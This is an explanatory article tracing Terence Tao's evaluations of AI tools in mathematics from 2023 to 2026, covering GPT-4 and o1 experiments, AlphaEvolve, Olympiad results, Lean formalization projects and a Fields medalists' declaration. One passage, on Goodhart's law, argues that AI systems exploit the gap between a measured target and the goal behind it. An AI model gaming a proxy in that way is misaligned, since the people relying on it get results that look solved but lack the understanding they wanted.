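# Terence Tao's assessments of AI in mathematics, 2023 to 2025

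## What did Tao find in GPT-4 in 2023, and what did Tao predict for 2026?

Terence Tao is an Australian and American mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who works on harmonic analysis, partial differential equations, combinatorics and number theory. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Early in 2023 he began trying AI systems on his own work and posting the results, mostly on the social network Mastodon. Mathematicians read the posts partly because of Tao's standing. Coda Story describes him as a "de facto spokesperson" for the field and credits his ability to explain it to both specialists and outsiders. For AI researchers, Tao was a tester who could judge answers at research level and who often linked to the full exchange. The GitHub user alreadydone, in *Mathematicians' reactions to AI (and formalization)*, noted that Chinese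 news sites had picked up Tao's ChatGPT experiments by 6 March 2023, weeks after he hosted a workshop on machine-assisted proof.

The systems Tao tried were large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to continue text, which can answer questions and write arguments or code. They generate text by predicting a likely next word, and the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has stressed that this procedure involves no notion of truth. When the resulting text is fluent but its content is invented, it is usually called a hallucination. A proof assistant, by contrast, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In an October 2024 interview with The Atlantic, reposted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2024), Tao described proof assistants as tools that "check whether a mathematical argument is correct or not".

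### Research questions

In one test, on 1 March 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 was released, Tao gave the current version of GPT a vaguely worded mathematical query. A good answer depended on recognising that a known result, Cramér's theorem, settled the question. Several results have that name and Tao did not specify which he meant. The most likely is the one on large deviations, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Cramér theorem*, which concerns the chance that a sum of many independent random quantities lands far from its expected value. It holds only if the expectation of e^(tX) is finite for every t close to zero, so an answer with the right vocabulary and the wrong details is no use as it stands. GPT's output mentioned some relevant concepts, but the details were "hallucinated nonsense", as Tao put it in September 2024, when he repeated the query on OpenAI's newer model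 o1 and got a satisfactory answer.

Tao (2023) wrote in a comment on his blog that June that LLMs were "still quite terrible" at solving research problems outright, so he gave GPT-4 an easier task. He told it to act as a collaborator on a test problem and suggest techniques and directions instead of a solution. He called the results "only mildly promising". The model was an enthusiastic sounding board and offered some relevant references and ideas, but Tao already knew most of them, and they were mixed with less relevant ones. He thought a junior researcher, or an established one working outside their own field, might gain more from the exercise. A few times the model raised a concept that was relevant in a way that was not obvious, but it could not explain coherently why. This was a less severe case of the problem in the Cramér example, where the model also made a good association but reasoned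 badly about it.

Tao put rough numbers on this at a panel that OpenAI (2023) hosted and published in October. When he had run out of ideas and asked for more, he might get eight suggestions, of which four or five would be obvious things that he knew would fail, two would be rubbish, and one or two would be useful. He gave the example of an identity that he wanted to prove. He already had a few approaches in mind, including asymptotic analysis (studying how quantities behave as they grow large), and as an experiment he asked the model to pretend to be a colleague giving advice. Most of its suggestions were generic, such as trying induction or working out examples, but it also suggested generating functions, a standard technique that represents a sequence of numbers as the coefficients of a power series so that the sequence can be studied with algebra. Tao had not thought of using them, though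 he called them an obvious choice in retrospect. That assessment seems right, since the model found no new mathematics but suggested a standard technique that an expert had overlooked through habit.

Even wrong answers had some value. Tao described reading an obviously bad suggestion and realising, while mentally correcting it, what he ought to do instead. But all these benefits depended on the user's expertise. Eight suggestions with one or two good ideas among them are much less useful to someone who can't quickly discard the rest.

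At the panel, Tao said that when he asked GPT direct questions in his own specialty, it answered like a slightly nervous undergraduate at the blackboard, improvising from superficial knowledge, sometimes correct and sometimes talking nonsense. It had much broader knowledge than a real undergraduate, and it could get through a complex problem if he broke it into steps and corrected each one, as he would in office hours. Without this guidance, it would make a mistake that compounded in later steps.

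### Chores and code

Tao's first clear success with GPT-4 was on an administrative task. He chaired the structure committee of the International Congress of Mathematicians and needed statistics on the speakers at the previous congress, including how many each section had after accounting for joint assignments. The data covered about 200 speakers and was in tables spread across web pages and PDFs. Normally he would have typed it all into a spreadsheet and then looked for the right formulas. With GPT-4, both jobs took a few minutes, and the only tedious part left was cutting and pasting. On 9 April 2023, Tao (2023) wrote that this was the first day he could definitively say that AI had saved him "a significant amount of tedious work".

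A reader asked Tao how he knew the figures were right. He answered that he could compute the total number of speakers in several ways and see whether the totals agreed. Another reader had tried almost the same task with the older GPT-3.5 and found so many errors that it was not worth the time. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that the improvement between models mattered as much as the choice of task.

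A coding test in September 2023 went less smoothly but was still useful. Euler's totient function φ(n) counts the whole numbers from 1 to n that share no factor with n other than 1. Tao wanted to compute M(n), the length of the longest subsequence of 1, 2, …, n along which φ never decreases. The first six values of φ are 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, so M(6) is 5, reached by leaving out either 5 or 6. GPT produced a routine for φ so clever that Tao needed a few minutes to see why it worked. Its code for M(n) was wrong because it considered only runs of consecutive integers. Tao fixed the code by hand and guessed that using GPT had saved him half an hour. He then checked the corrected program against his own calculations up to n = 10 and against a published value, M(10,000) = 1,276.

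Talia Ringer, who replied to the post, usually found it slower to patch such code than to write it fresh. Tao replied that he did not program in Python regularly and would otherwise have had to look up nearly every line, so almost-correct code with the right syntax gave him a head start. For mathematical proofs, he agreed with Ringer that it was better to start from scratch, because a not-quite-correct argument would not help him much. At the OpenAI panel he said that the model was most useful for his "secondary tasks", where he had little skill but enough to judge the output. He was coding a lot more as a result.

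One experience suggested that AI might become able to do more. While writing a blog post, Tao split an integral into three pieces and typed out how to estimate the first. GitHub Copilot, an AI system that completes text in an editor, then wrote about two paragraphs estimating the other two, all of it correct. Tao told the panel he could imagine a mathematician solving one of 1,000 similar problems in full detail and leaving the other 999 to the machine.

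### A function and a probability kernel

In a Mastodon post of 5 March 2023, Tao had already used a mathematical analogy to explain why such tools need different handling. Tao wrote that ordinary software resembles a function f: X → Y. Each input x in the domain X gives one definite output f(x), and an input outside the domain gives an error or garbage. His example was the compiler for LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians write in. The compiler returns the same perfect PDF every time it runs on correctly formatted code. A misplaced brace may produce a badly mangled page, but the failure is usually easy to see.

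An AI tool is closer to a probability kernel, μ: X → Pr(Y), where Pr(Y) is the set of probability distributions on Y. Each input x determines a distribution μₓ, and the user receives one random draw from it. Tao supposed that μₓ is "somewhat concentrated around the perfect result" f(x), with some random deviation. Such a tool handles noisy or badly formatted input far better, but its errors are often subtle, because a draw that misses f(x) still looks like f(x) until someone inspects it closely. Tao therefore thought that an AI compiler for LaTeX would be useful, but that the user would have to work with it interactively rather than "click once and forget".

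The picture also explains the compounding errors that Tao later described at the panel. Suppose, for illustration, that each step of an argument has a 95% chance of being right and that errors are independent. A 20-step argument then has only about a 36% chance of being entirely right. Correcting the model after every step keeps errors from compounding, and Tao was doing this when he treated it like a student in office hours.

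Mathematicians replying to the post questioned its assumptions. John Baez pointed out that randomness is not essential, since a sufficiently complicated deterministic function may be easiest to model as a kernel anyway. Another commenter raised a more damaging objection, that "somewhat concentrated" was a huge assumption given how badly LLMs handled negation and how routinely they contradicted themselves. Others compared LLMs with floating-point arithmetic, the approximate arithmetic of ordinary computers, whose answers can also be wrong without looking wrong. But one can often prove a bound on floating-point error, and nobody had such a bound for an LLM, so the user had to check the answers, as Tao did with the speaker totals and the published value of M(10,000).

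Checking proofs is laborious, and in June 2023 Tao warned that it had become more so. Experienced mathematicians can often recognize a hopeless argument by its style. In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, Tao (2023) wrote that such signals are "of little use with LLM-generated mathematics", because the text persuasively imitates an expert whether or not the argument has any substance. Only a line-by-line reading can settle that. When a blog reader asked whether GPT-4 might catch mistakes that referees miss, Tao answered that unassisted error checking would not be feasible "any time soon". He saw more promise in LLMs that help to translate proofs into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean.

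### The co-author prediction

The warning and Tao's best-known forecast both come from a short essay published on 12 June 2023 in the *AI Anthology*, a Microsoft collection edited by Eric Horvitz. Its contributors had an early version of GPT-4 to evaluate. The essay is warmer in tone than the blog comments of the following week. Tao reported that when he gave GPT-4 the first few pages of a recent preprint, it produced half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask at a talk on the paper. He found that careful prompts worked less well than giving it large amounts of raw text. AI of 2023, he wrote, could already give a working mathematician "suggestive hints and promising leads".

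Tao expected that the AI of 2026 would, "when used properly", be a "trustworthy co-author" for mathematicians and for researchers in many other fields, provided it was integrated with tools such as "formal proof verifiers, internet search, and symbolic math packages". He wrote "say" before the year, so 2026 was an approximate date.

Tao did not say what each tool was for, but his tests suggest that a proof verifier would catch arguments that only look right, a search engine would catch invented references, and an algebra package would catch slips in long calculations. On this reading, the forecast is about a competent user working with all of these tools together, and it could come true even if a chatbot alone remained unreliable. The condition "when used properly" is looser, and it makes the forecast hard to refute because one can always blame a bad result on the user.

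Shortened versions left out most of the detail in Tao's prediction. The Decoder's *Terence Tao thinks we are largely unprepared for the advent of LLMs* reduced it to the claim that AI could be a "trusted co-author" by 2026. This omits the conditions that the AI be combined with other tools and used properly. It also changes "trustworthy" to "trusted", which describes people's attitudes rather than the quality of the work.

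In a February 2026 interview with The Atlantic, Tao judged his forecast close to schedule, with AI at the level of a junior co-author. "Junior" is a qualification, since one normally checks a junior colleague's work, but it fits the forecast, which assumed AI would be used with proof verifiers. That spring he also told Quanta Magazine, for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that 2025 was when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), a profile on the company's site, he had moved over the previous year or so from cautious experiments to regular use. The uses it names, making images and code for his research, are still the secondary tasks of 2023.

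### A ranking of risks

A week after the essay came out, a reader of Tao's blog asked for his thoughts on preventing an "AI apocalypse". Tao replied by ranking risks for the near and medium term. He ranked malicious humans assisted by AI highest, followed by malicious humans, panic that shuts down beneficial uses of AI, socioeconomic disruption from its adoption, and people using AI incorrectly. He put autonomous AI malfunction last, with a "much less than" sign between it and the risk above it.

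His reason was that the misuse had already begun. People were using AI to write better-targeted spam and phishing messages, and he expected AI-assisted disinformation and attacks on infrastructure to need serious defences soon. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, on which he served, was working on both. He added that this work would build expertise and "antibodies" against malfunctioning autonomous AI in later decades, and might be the most practical way to develop such defences. This is a fair argument for starting with misuse, but a much weaker one for ranking autonomous malfunction so far below everything else. Tao gave no probabilities and no separate argument for that ranking.

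## What did the "mediocre graduate student" remark mean, and how did Tao's verdict change?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. GPT-4 normally began its answer at once, but o1 was an LLM trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps first, mostly hidden from the user, in which it could check a step or drop an approach. OpenAI marketed the new models as solving problems "much like a person", as Matteo Wong noted in the Atlantic interview that the UCLA Faculty Association reposted. Tao had access to a prototype and described three experiments with it on Mastodon, with links to the conversations. His "mediocre graduate student" remark, which became his most quoted about AI, comes from that post.

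### Three tests of o1

The first test repeated a vaguely worded question from 2023 that can be answered with Cramér's theorem. This time o1 identified the theorem, and Tao called the answer "perfectly satisfactory". The test mainly measures recall, since the result is in the literature and the model has to find it and state it correctly. o1's answer improved on GPT's 2023 answer largely in accuracy.

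For the second test, Tao gave o1 a challenging problem in complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers. He had earlier asked GPT-4 to help write up a proof of it. o1 did better than previous models, but Tao found the results "still slightly disappointing". The model could reach a correct and well-written solution with a lot of hints and prodding, but it did not produce the key conceptual ideas on its own and made some non-trivial mistakes.

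Tao told The Atlantic more about what seems to be the same session. He gave the model a hint, but it ignored him and tried something else, which failed. When he explained this, it apologised, followed his instructions reasonably well and got stuck again, so he had to correct it again. He said it could do "all the routine things" but never found the cleverest steps.

The third test was to start a formalization, which means rewriting an ordinary proof in a language that a proof assistant, in this case Lean, can check. Tao wanted to derive one form of the prime number theorem from another. The theorem describes how the primes thin out, and it has several equivalent forms. One says that the number of primes up to x is approximately x/ln x, with a relative error that shrinks to zero as x grows. Another says that the sum of ln p over all primes p up to x is approximately x, in the same sense. Moving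 between such forms is standard, but it takes a number of steps, and each must be spelled out precisely in Lean. Tao asked the model only to split the result into smaller lemmas and state each one in Lean, leaving the proofs for later.

Tao thought o1 understood this task well and made a sensible initial breakdown of it. Its code contained several mistakes, which he attributed to a lack of up-to-date information about Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of proved mathematics. He could imagine an equally capable model being "extremely useful" in formalization projects if a developer tuned it on Lean and Mathlib and built it into a code editor.

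### The phrase and its correction

Tao likened the session to supervising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". The remark comes straight after his account of the complex-analysis problem and describes only that test. He was comparing the experience of supervising o1 with that of supervising a student, when the supervisor knows the solution and has to keep correcting someone who doesn't. People who quote the remark as Tao's grade for o1 treat the most disappointing of three results as his overall verdict.

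They also tend to leave out the next two sentences. Tao said that o1 had improved on its predecessors, which he placed nearer to "an actually incompetent graduate student". He then wrote that reaching the level of a competent graduate student might take only "one or two further iterations of improved capability" and integration with tools such as computer algebra packages and proof assistants. At that point he could see AI being of significant use in research-level tasks. The full passage is fairly optimistic and, like his 2023 co-author prediction, assumes that AI will be combined with other tools.

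Tao came to regret the wording because it had inadvertently given the impression that human students could be ranked on a fixed, one-dimensional scale of competence. He edited the post so that each comparison was with a "(static simulation of a)" graduate student, and added a clarification in which he apologised. He wrote that contributing to an existing research project is a relatively minor part of graduate study, and that a student who is weak at it may have the creativity, independence or work ethic to become a more successful mathematician than one who is strong at it. Students may also become quite proficient after a few years at things they first struggled with. The clarification did not change his assessment of o1's work on the problem.

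When Wong raised the phrase in the Atlantic interview, Tao said it had gone viral but "got misinterpreted". He had been thinking of research assistants, who work through the tedious computations needed to flesh out an idea. Wong suggested that o1 was then a mediocre or incompetent research assistant, and Tao agreed.

Tao said he was more patient with graduate students because even one who failed a task completely could learn from it. An AI told that its approach doesn't work will apologise and perhaps change course for a while, he said, but sometimes "it just snaps back to the thing it tried before", and a new session starts from nothing. He said his feedback to GPT-4 might make up 0.00001 percent of GPT-5's training data, a figure he plainly meant loosely.

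This is a good argument about any given model, and it explains why a fixed score suits a model better than it suits a person. A supervisor who corrects a chatbot mostly doesn't get the later benefit that comes from correcting a student. But the argument gives little reason to expect the technology to stop improving. AI companies replace their models every few months, and Tao assumed they would when he estimated one or two further iterations.

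Tao did expect to do research by talking with a chatbot eventually. He compared this to chess, where a reasonably good player can guess which moves are promising and have an engine check 20 moves ahead. A mathematician could likewise propose an approach and have the AI spend the hours needed to find out whether it works.

### Better results on narrower tasks in 2025

Much of the evidence from 2025 concerned tasks unlike the complex-analysis problem. In January, Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University began working with Adam Wagner and Bogdan Georgiev of Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini model to write computer programs. According to Quanta Magazine, these are Python programs that may run to hundreds of lines, which AlphaEvolve then "evolves" with genetic algorithms to search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. The four gave it a new problem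 every day or two for a few months.

By late May the team had tried 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36, and fell short in 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The team needed only a day or two for each, though they weren't experts in many of the areas, so the gain was mostly in speed and range. The problems also suited AlphaEvolve, which needs a quantity to optimize so that it can discard bad attempts automatically. A problem that depends on finding a missing idea, like the complex-analysis one, doesn't provide such a quantity.

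Tao summed up current models as "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", work that he called tedious and thankless. He added that their successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". The AlphaEvolve study is more informative than most announcements because it reports how many problems were tried.

The same concern shaped his response to the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students. In July 2025 several AI models each solved five of its six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. That was the threshold for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won. Tao warned on Mastodon against comparing such results directly with human medals. He asked readers to imagine a team leader who rewrites the questions more conveniently, lets the students use computer tools, steers them away from dead ends and submits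 only their best answers. The students would still have produced the solutions, but their score would not be comparable with one earned under the usual rules. He wanted AI companies to settle and disclose their methods before a competition.

Some readers thought Tao had missed the larger story by devoting his thread to test conditions in the week that AI reached the gold-medal standard. By OpenAI's account, its model had none of those advantages, so most of his examples did not apply to it. The complaint about emphasis is fair, but Tao did not name OpenAI, and a company's description of its own success doesn't show how many other entrants tried and did not report their results.

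That autumn Tao reported a more everyday success with a question from MathOverflow, a site where research mathematicians post problems. He had a theoretical analysis and needed concrete numbers that satisfied certain inequalities. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says ChatGPT saved him hours solving a math problem*, he first asked ChatGPT for Python code to search for them, but had trouble with the running time and the choice of parameters. He then worked through the problem with the model step by step, and it eventually suggested parameters that worked. Tao confirmed them with a short script that ChatGPT had also written.

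Tao encountered no hallucinations, and ChatGPT corrected several mathematical mistakes in his requests before writing any code. With the totient program of 2023, Tao had corrected the model's error. He estimated that the later task would have taken him hours by hand, and said that without AI he probably wouldn't have attempted a numerical search. The task still favored ChatGPT, because a short calculation could confirm the answer.

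AI tools also began to solve problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left about a thousand of them, which vary widely in difficulty. Tao, who helped track the results, called them "cheap wins". He explained why at a public conversation in Los Angeles on 4 March 2026, recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). Mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for decades, and AI had not really helped with those. With fairly minimal human supervision, AI had solved perhaps 20 or 30 of the many other problems, which had stayed open because almost nobody had followed them up.

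Some of the wins were less impressive than they looked. Tao said that people on social media would announce that AI had solved an open Erdős problem, and in many cases someone would find about a day later that the literature already contained a very similar result, proved by a similar method. It was impossible to say for sure whether the model had drawn on the older proof. The person who found that proof had often used an AI search tool, so AI could also help correct the credit.

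### "Ready for primetime"

The best-known statement of Tao's 2026 verdict comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in it. In an article of 6 March, the company reported that Tao had told a conference that week that current models were "ready for primetime", because in mathematics and theoretical physics AI now "saves more time than it wastes". OpenAI used the first phrase in its headline. The second is a much weaker claim, since a tool can save more time than it wastes and still waste a lot. OpenAI also paraphrased Tao as finding the models useful as assistants but not peers, and less helpful as sources of deep original ideas.

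At the same conference, on 4 March, Tao spoke with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The transcript does not contain the phrase "ready for primetime". The host, James Donovan of OpenAI, began by recalling an earlier verdict of "a very ineffective grad student". Tao answered that the tools had become a lot more powerful and that he used some of them all the time. He said AI literature search had surpassed traditional searches. He used AI to plot things, try to prove inequalities he believed, and work out lemmas he thought he could prove but couldn't be bothered to. But he had "not yet found it to be useful at the deepest level", when he was trying to solve a problem with pen and paper or with a colleague, and he could not converse with it at the level he needed.

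So Tao was not yet doing research by conversing with AI, as he had imagined in 2024, though he was using it for an assistant's routine tasks. Other mathematicians were further along. Johannes Schmitt of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Zurich told Quanta Magazine that over the course of 2025 LLMs "became good conversation partners", provided that one could ignore their bad ideas. His experience may have differed from Tao's partly because they tolerated errors differently and partly because they wanted different things from the conversation.

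Tao usually contrasted AI's breadth with human depth. In 2024 he told The Atlantic that AI was good at turning billions of pieces of data into one good answer, while humans could take ten observations and make "really inspired guesses". He expected AI to open up broad projects, perhaps shallower than traditional ones but much larger in scale. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled one section of his 2026 interview with Tao "AI makes papers richer and broader, but not deeper". In that interview, Tao said that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, so the bottleneck was now deciding which ones were any good. In 2023 he had sifted through eight suggestions to find one or two good ones, and he now said that science as a whole faced the same task, with thousands of theories for a single problem.

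The contrast was accurate for the tools of early 2026, but it was soon out of date. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, ran a second round with models publicly available on 28 May. Its ten problems came from working mathematicians who knew the solutions and had never posted them online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems for correctness and exposition. Tao reported in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that at least one system passed on seven of the ten, with an answer that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The cost per problem was tens to hundreds of dollars. Seven is the combined score of the four systems, so a user of any one system would have got fewer. But the conditions were close to the controlled ones Tao had asked for after the Olympiad, and the problems were much harder than the chores he was giving AI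 in March.

### From capability to purpose

Tao's essay grew out of a lecture he gave in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and it largely sets aside the question of how capable AI is. He asks readers to suppose that AI will soon do a reasonable fraction of research tasks, and then to consider what mathematicians want from research. Their goals include solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. These goals used to advance together because someone who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which others learned and which eventually reached the textbooks. The number of problems solved was therefore a tolerable proxy for progress toward the other goals.

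Tao then applied Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. He argued that AI systems are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and the thing it stands for, and that AI companies have financial reasons to pursue results they can quote. A problem may then be solved without producing the technique, the trained students or the textbook chapter. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes him as saying in the lecture that relying on outcomes alone had worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process".

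On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners publicly made a version of this argument. Tao (2026) published the text on his blog, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and wrote that he was proud to be one of the signatories. They accepted that LLMs could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics, but argued that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harmed the subject. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding and insight. They objected that companies often announced solutions too quickly to write them up properly or cite earlier work, and that mass production of true-or-false statements could "destroy fertile ground". They also wrote that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study.

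Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had recently become more concerned about AI. A few months before, he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. On 9 September he referred on his blog to "that infamous advertisement" and wrote that companies were increasingly racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

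Tao's opinion of the companies had clearly changed, but his argument about proxies was older. At the OpenAI event in March he had compared solving a problem to hiking to a waterfall. Hikers see wildlife, meet other people and glimpse places to visit next. Nobody used to list these as reasons for going, because they came with the walk. AI is like a helicopter that takes visitors straight to the waterfall, so they miss all of this. By September AI was solving famous problems, so the losses were harder to treat as hypothetical. In an October interview with the video channel Numberphile, which McBurnett quotes in *After the heroes* (2026), Tao said that "exciting new things are possible, but some things are being lost".

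The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, though Tim Gowers, another Fields Medalist, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen argued that a community can work together to interpret an AI proof in the same way.

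That answers the worry about any single proof better than the worry about volume. The work on finite simple groups spanned decades, whereas Tao feared in August that AI would produce proofs faster than volunteers could referee and explain them. The database of Erdős problems already held dozens of AI submissions, and no expert had yet offered to check a substantial number of them.

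## Why did Tao tie AI to machine-checked proof?

If AI produces proofs faster than volunteers can referee them, one remedy is to have machines check them. Tao was already working toward this in 2023, when LLMs could barely write proofs worth refereeing. Hartnett explains in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that proof assistants are attractive because they let people break a problem into small chunks, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct.

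### The argument

In a discussion on 3 December 2024, recorded in OpenAI's *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025), Tao said that if one step in a hundred is wrong, the whole proof can fail. His 2023 tests had shown LLMs making such mistakes in fluent prose. Tao thought an AI that was right 99% of the time was fine for spotting patterns or suggesting conjectures, if there was another way to check its output. He called proof assistants "basically indispensable" for complex arguments, in which one mistake can spread.

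His remedy was to make the model write its proof in Lean. If the code compiles, the proof is valid; otherwise, the model gets the error message and tries again. This makes even a model that fails nine times out of ten usable, because a mathematician doesn't have to read the failed attempts, which waste only computing time. But the method doesn't help if the model never finds the right idea, and in 2024 it produced only short proofs, at about the level of undergraduate homework. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could do harder ones with three days of computing, which Tao said "doesn't scale".

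AI could also make formal proofs easier to write. In *Machine assisted proof*, Tao (2024) estimated that writing a correct formal proof was about 20 times as hard as writing a correct informal one. Much of the extra work goes into things that mathematicians regard as obvious. For example, they treat (A × B) × C and A × (B × C) as the same object, but in most formal systems they are different, and someone has to write the code that connects them. LLMs could do some of this tedious work while the proof assistant filtered out their hallucinations. Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to making formal proofs easier to write than informal ones.

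Machine checking also lets strangers work together. Mathematical collaborations rarely have more than about five authors, partly because each author has to trust and verify the others' work. When Lean checks the proofs, participants can accept a lemma from someone none of them has met. Tao expected mathematicians to divide their work as software companies do, among project managers, specialists and AI tools.

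Mark Chen of OpenAI was less committed to formal mathematics. He said at the same event that the company was doing somewhat less work on it than before, because it wanted to explore reasoning in full generality and hoped that skills learned in one field would carry over to others.

### Two projects in 2023

Tao first tried formalization on a new paper of his own. On 21 October 2023, Tao (2023) reported that a proof of less than a page had taken 200 lines of Lean. The paper asserted without proof that log(eᵗ + a) is convex for every a > 0, which is a routine calculus exercise because the second derivative, aeᵗ/(eᵗ + a)², is positive. Formalizing that claim and the standard inequality he then applied took about 50 lines.

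The next part was slower. On 27 October Tao (2023) wrote that each line of the proof had taken about an hour. In the first week his ignorance of Lean had held him back, but by then the bottleneck was Lean's tools, which could not simplify complicated expressions with exponents as a computer algebra package does. Even 2e − 2 ≤ 8(e − 2) stumped him for a while, because he had to prove it in Lean rather than check it on a calculator. The inequality amounts to e ≥ 7/3, which Tao eventually proved by using the first terms of the series for e to show that e ≥ 1 + 1 + 1/2.

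His second project was a group effort. With Tim Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners, Tao had just proved a case of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a central problem in additive combinatorics. This case concerns a finite set A of vectors whose coordinates are 0 or 1, added modulo 2. The four proved that if the set of all sums of two elements of A is at most K times as large as A, then A can be covered by shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A, and the number of copies needed grows no faster than a power of K.

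About 20 people formalized the 33-page written proof in three weeks, finishing on 5 December 2023. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, Tao (2023) estimated that he had written only about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time on the mathematics and on coordinating the others. He found this encouraging because it suggested that mathematicians could lead such projects without being expert Lean programmers. The group found only very minor typos in the paper.

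This result may not generalize far. Johan Commelin, who had led an earlier formalization, pointed out that Tao got a lot of help because the project was so high-profile. The subject also suited formalization. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, described work of this kind as "flying relatively close to the axioms", whereas a new paper in algebraic number theory may rest on thousands of pages of earlier material. Commelin's project, for example, took about eighteen months to formalize a ten-page proof in a field with enormous prerequisites.

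### How a blueprint divides the work

The volunteers worked from a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits a proof into small linked statements. Software attaches each statement to its Lean code and draws a colored graph of how the statements depend on each other, so anyone can see which pieces are finished.

A small lemma from the Freiman–Ruzsa project shows how this works. The proof relies on entropy, written H[X], which measures how uncertain a random quantity X is. It also uses a kind of distance between two such quantities:

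d[X; Y] = H[X′ − Y′] − ½H[X] − ½H[Y],

where X′ and Y′ are independent copies of X and Y. The lemma says that quantities a small distance apart have similar entropies: |H[X] − H[Y]| ≤ 2d[X; Y]. One can divide it into four tasks.

1. Define entropy and the distance in Lean.
2. Prove that H[X′ − Y′] ≥ H[X]. Learning Y′ can't increase the average uncertainty about X′ − Y′, and once Y′ is known, all that remains uncertain is X′.
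3. Prove in the same way that H[X′ − Y′] ≥ H[Y].
4. Combine the two. H[X′ − Y′] is at least the larger of H[X] and H[Y], so d[X; Y] is at least the larger minus their average, which is half the difference between them. Doubling gives the lemma.

The fourth task requires only school algebra and the statements of the second and third. Someone can start it before those two are proved, because Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof. On 19 November, Tao (2023) called this separation "decoupling": people could prove a lemma without fully understanding the whole proof, mathematicians could edit the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and Lean experts could improve the code without knowing the field.

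Most of the effort went into groundwork like the first task. Rémy Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines, and by his account all of them were about the notions of entropy in the paper's appendix rather than its main part.

Someone also has to write the blueprint, and Tao (2023) concluded on 27 November that this was as important as the formalization itself. He could write most of it in advance, largely from the paper, because the proof was fairly short and elementary. A larger project would need a group of mathematicians to write its blueprint.

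### Twenty-two million small questions

In September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to see whether the method would also work when nobody had a proof to start from. The project studies magmas, which are sets with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into a third, with no further rules. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The project aimed to determine, for every pair of the 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times, whether the first law implies the second.

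One magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second is enough to refute an implication. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). One counterexample has the elements 0 and 1, with x ◇ y equal to 0 if both x and y are 1, and 1 otherwise. The order of x and y makes no difference, so the operation is commutative, but it is not associative because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1.

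Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that more than fifty contributors settled all 22,028,942 implications by 14 April 2025. About 37% are true. The methods overlapped, so there is no clean division of credit among people, older software and LLMs, but the paper's figures give a good idea of the proportions:

- **Brute force.** A search through all the roughly 4.3 billion magmas with two to four elements refuted 13.6 million implications, about 62% of the total and nearly all of the false ones. It needed only 524 different magmas and 165 hours of processor time.
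- **Automated theorem provers.** These programs, which are older than LLMs and search for proofs by fixed logical rules, could establish a set of true implications from which all the others follow. Only 10,657 of the 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof.
- **People.** Contributors proved a very small number of the true implications by hand. They mattered far more for perhaps two dozen false ones that needed delicate, specially built counterexamples. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.
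- **LLMs.** ChatGPT guessed a set of rewriting rules that, once verified, settled every implication from one law. LLMs also helped to write code for the project's visual tools and completed lines of Lean. On most of the difficult cases they suggested nothing useful that the participants couldn't already propose.

In December 2024 Tao said he had thought the project ideal for AI, but traditional computation had settled perhaps 99% of the questions. The AI tools could recover much of that easy 99% but had contributed little to the rest. The result supports half of his argument. Lean did let a large group of people and programs combine work that none of them could verify alone, but LLMs still played a minor part.

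A side experiment shows why machine checking mattered. Participants trained a small neural network to predict whether one law implies another, and it was right 99.7% of the time. On a graph of this size, that still means about 66,000 wrong answers, with nothing to identify them.

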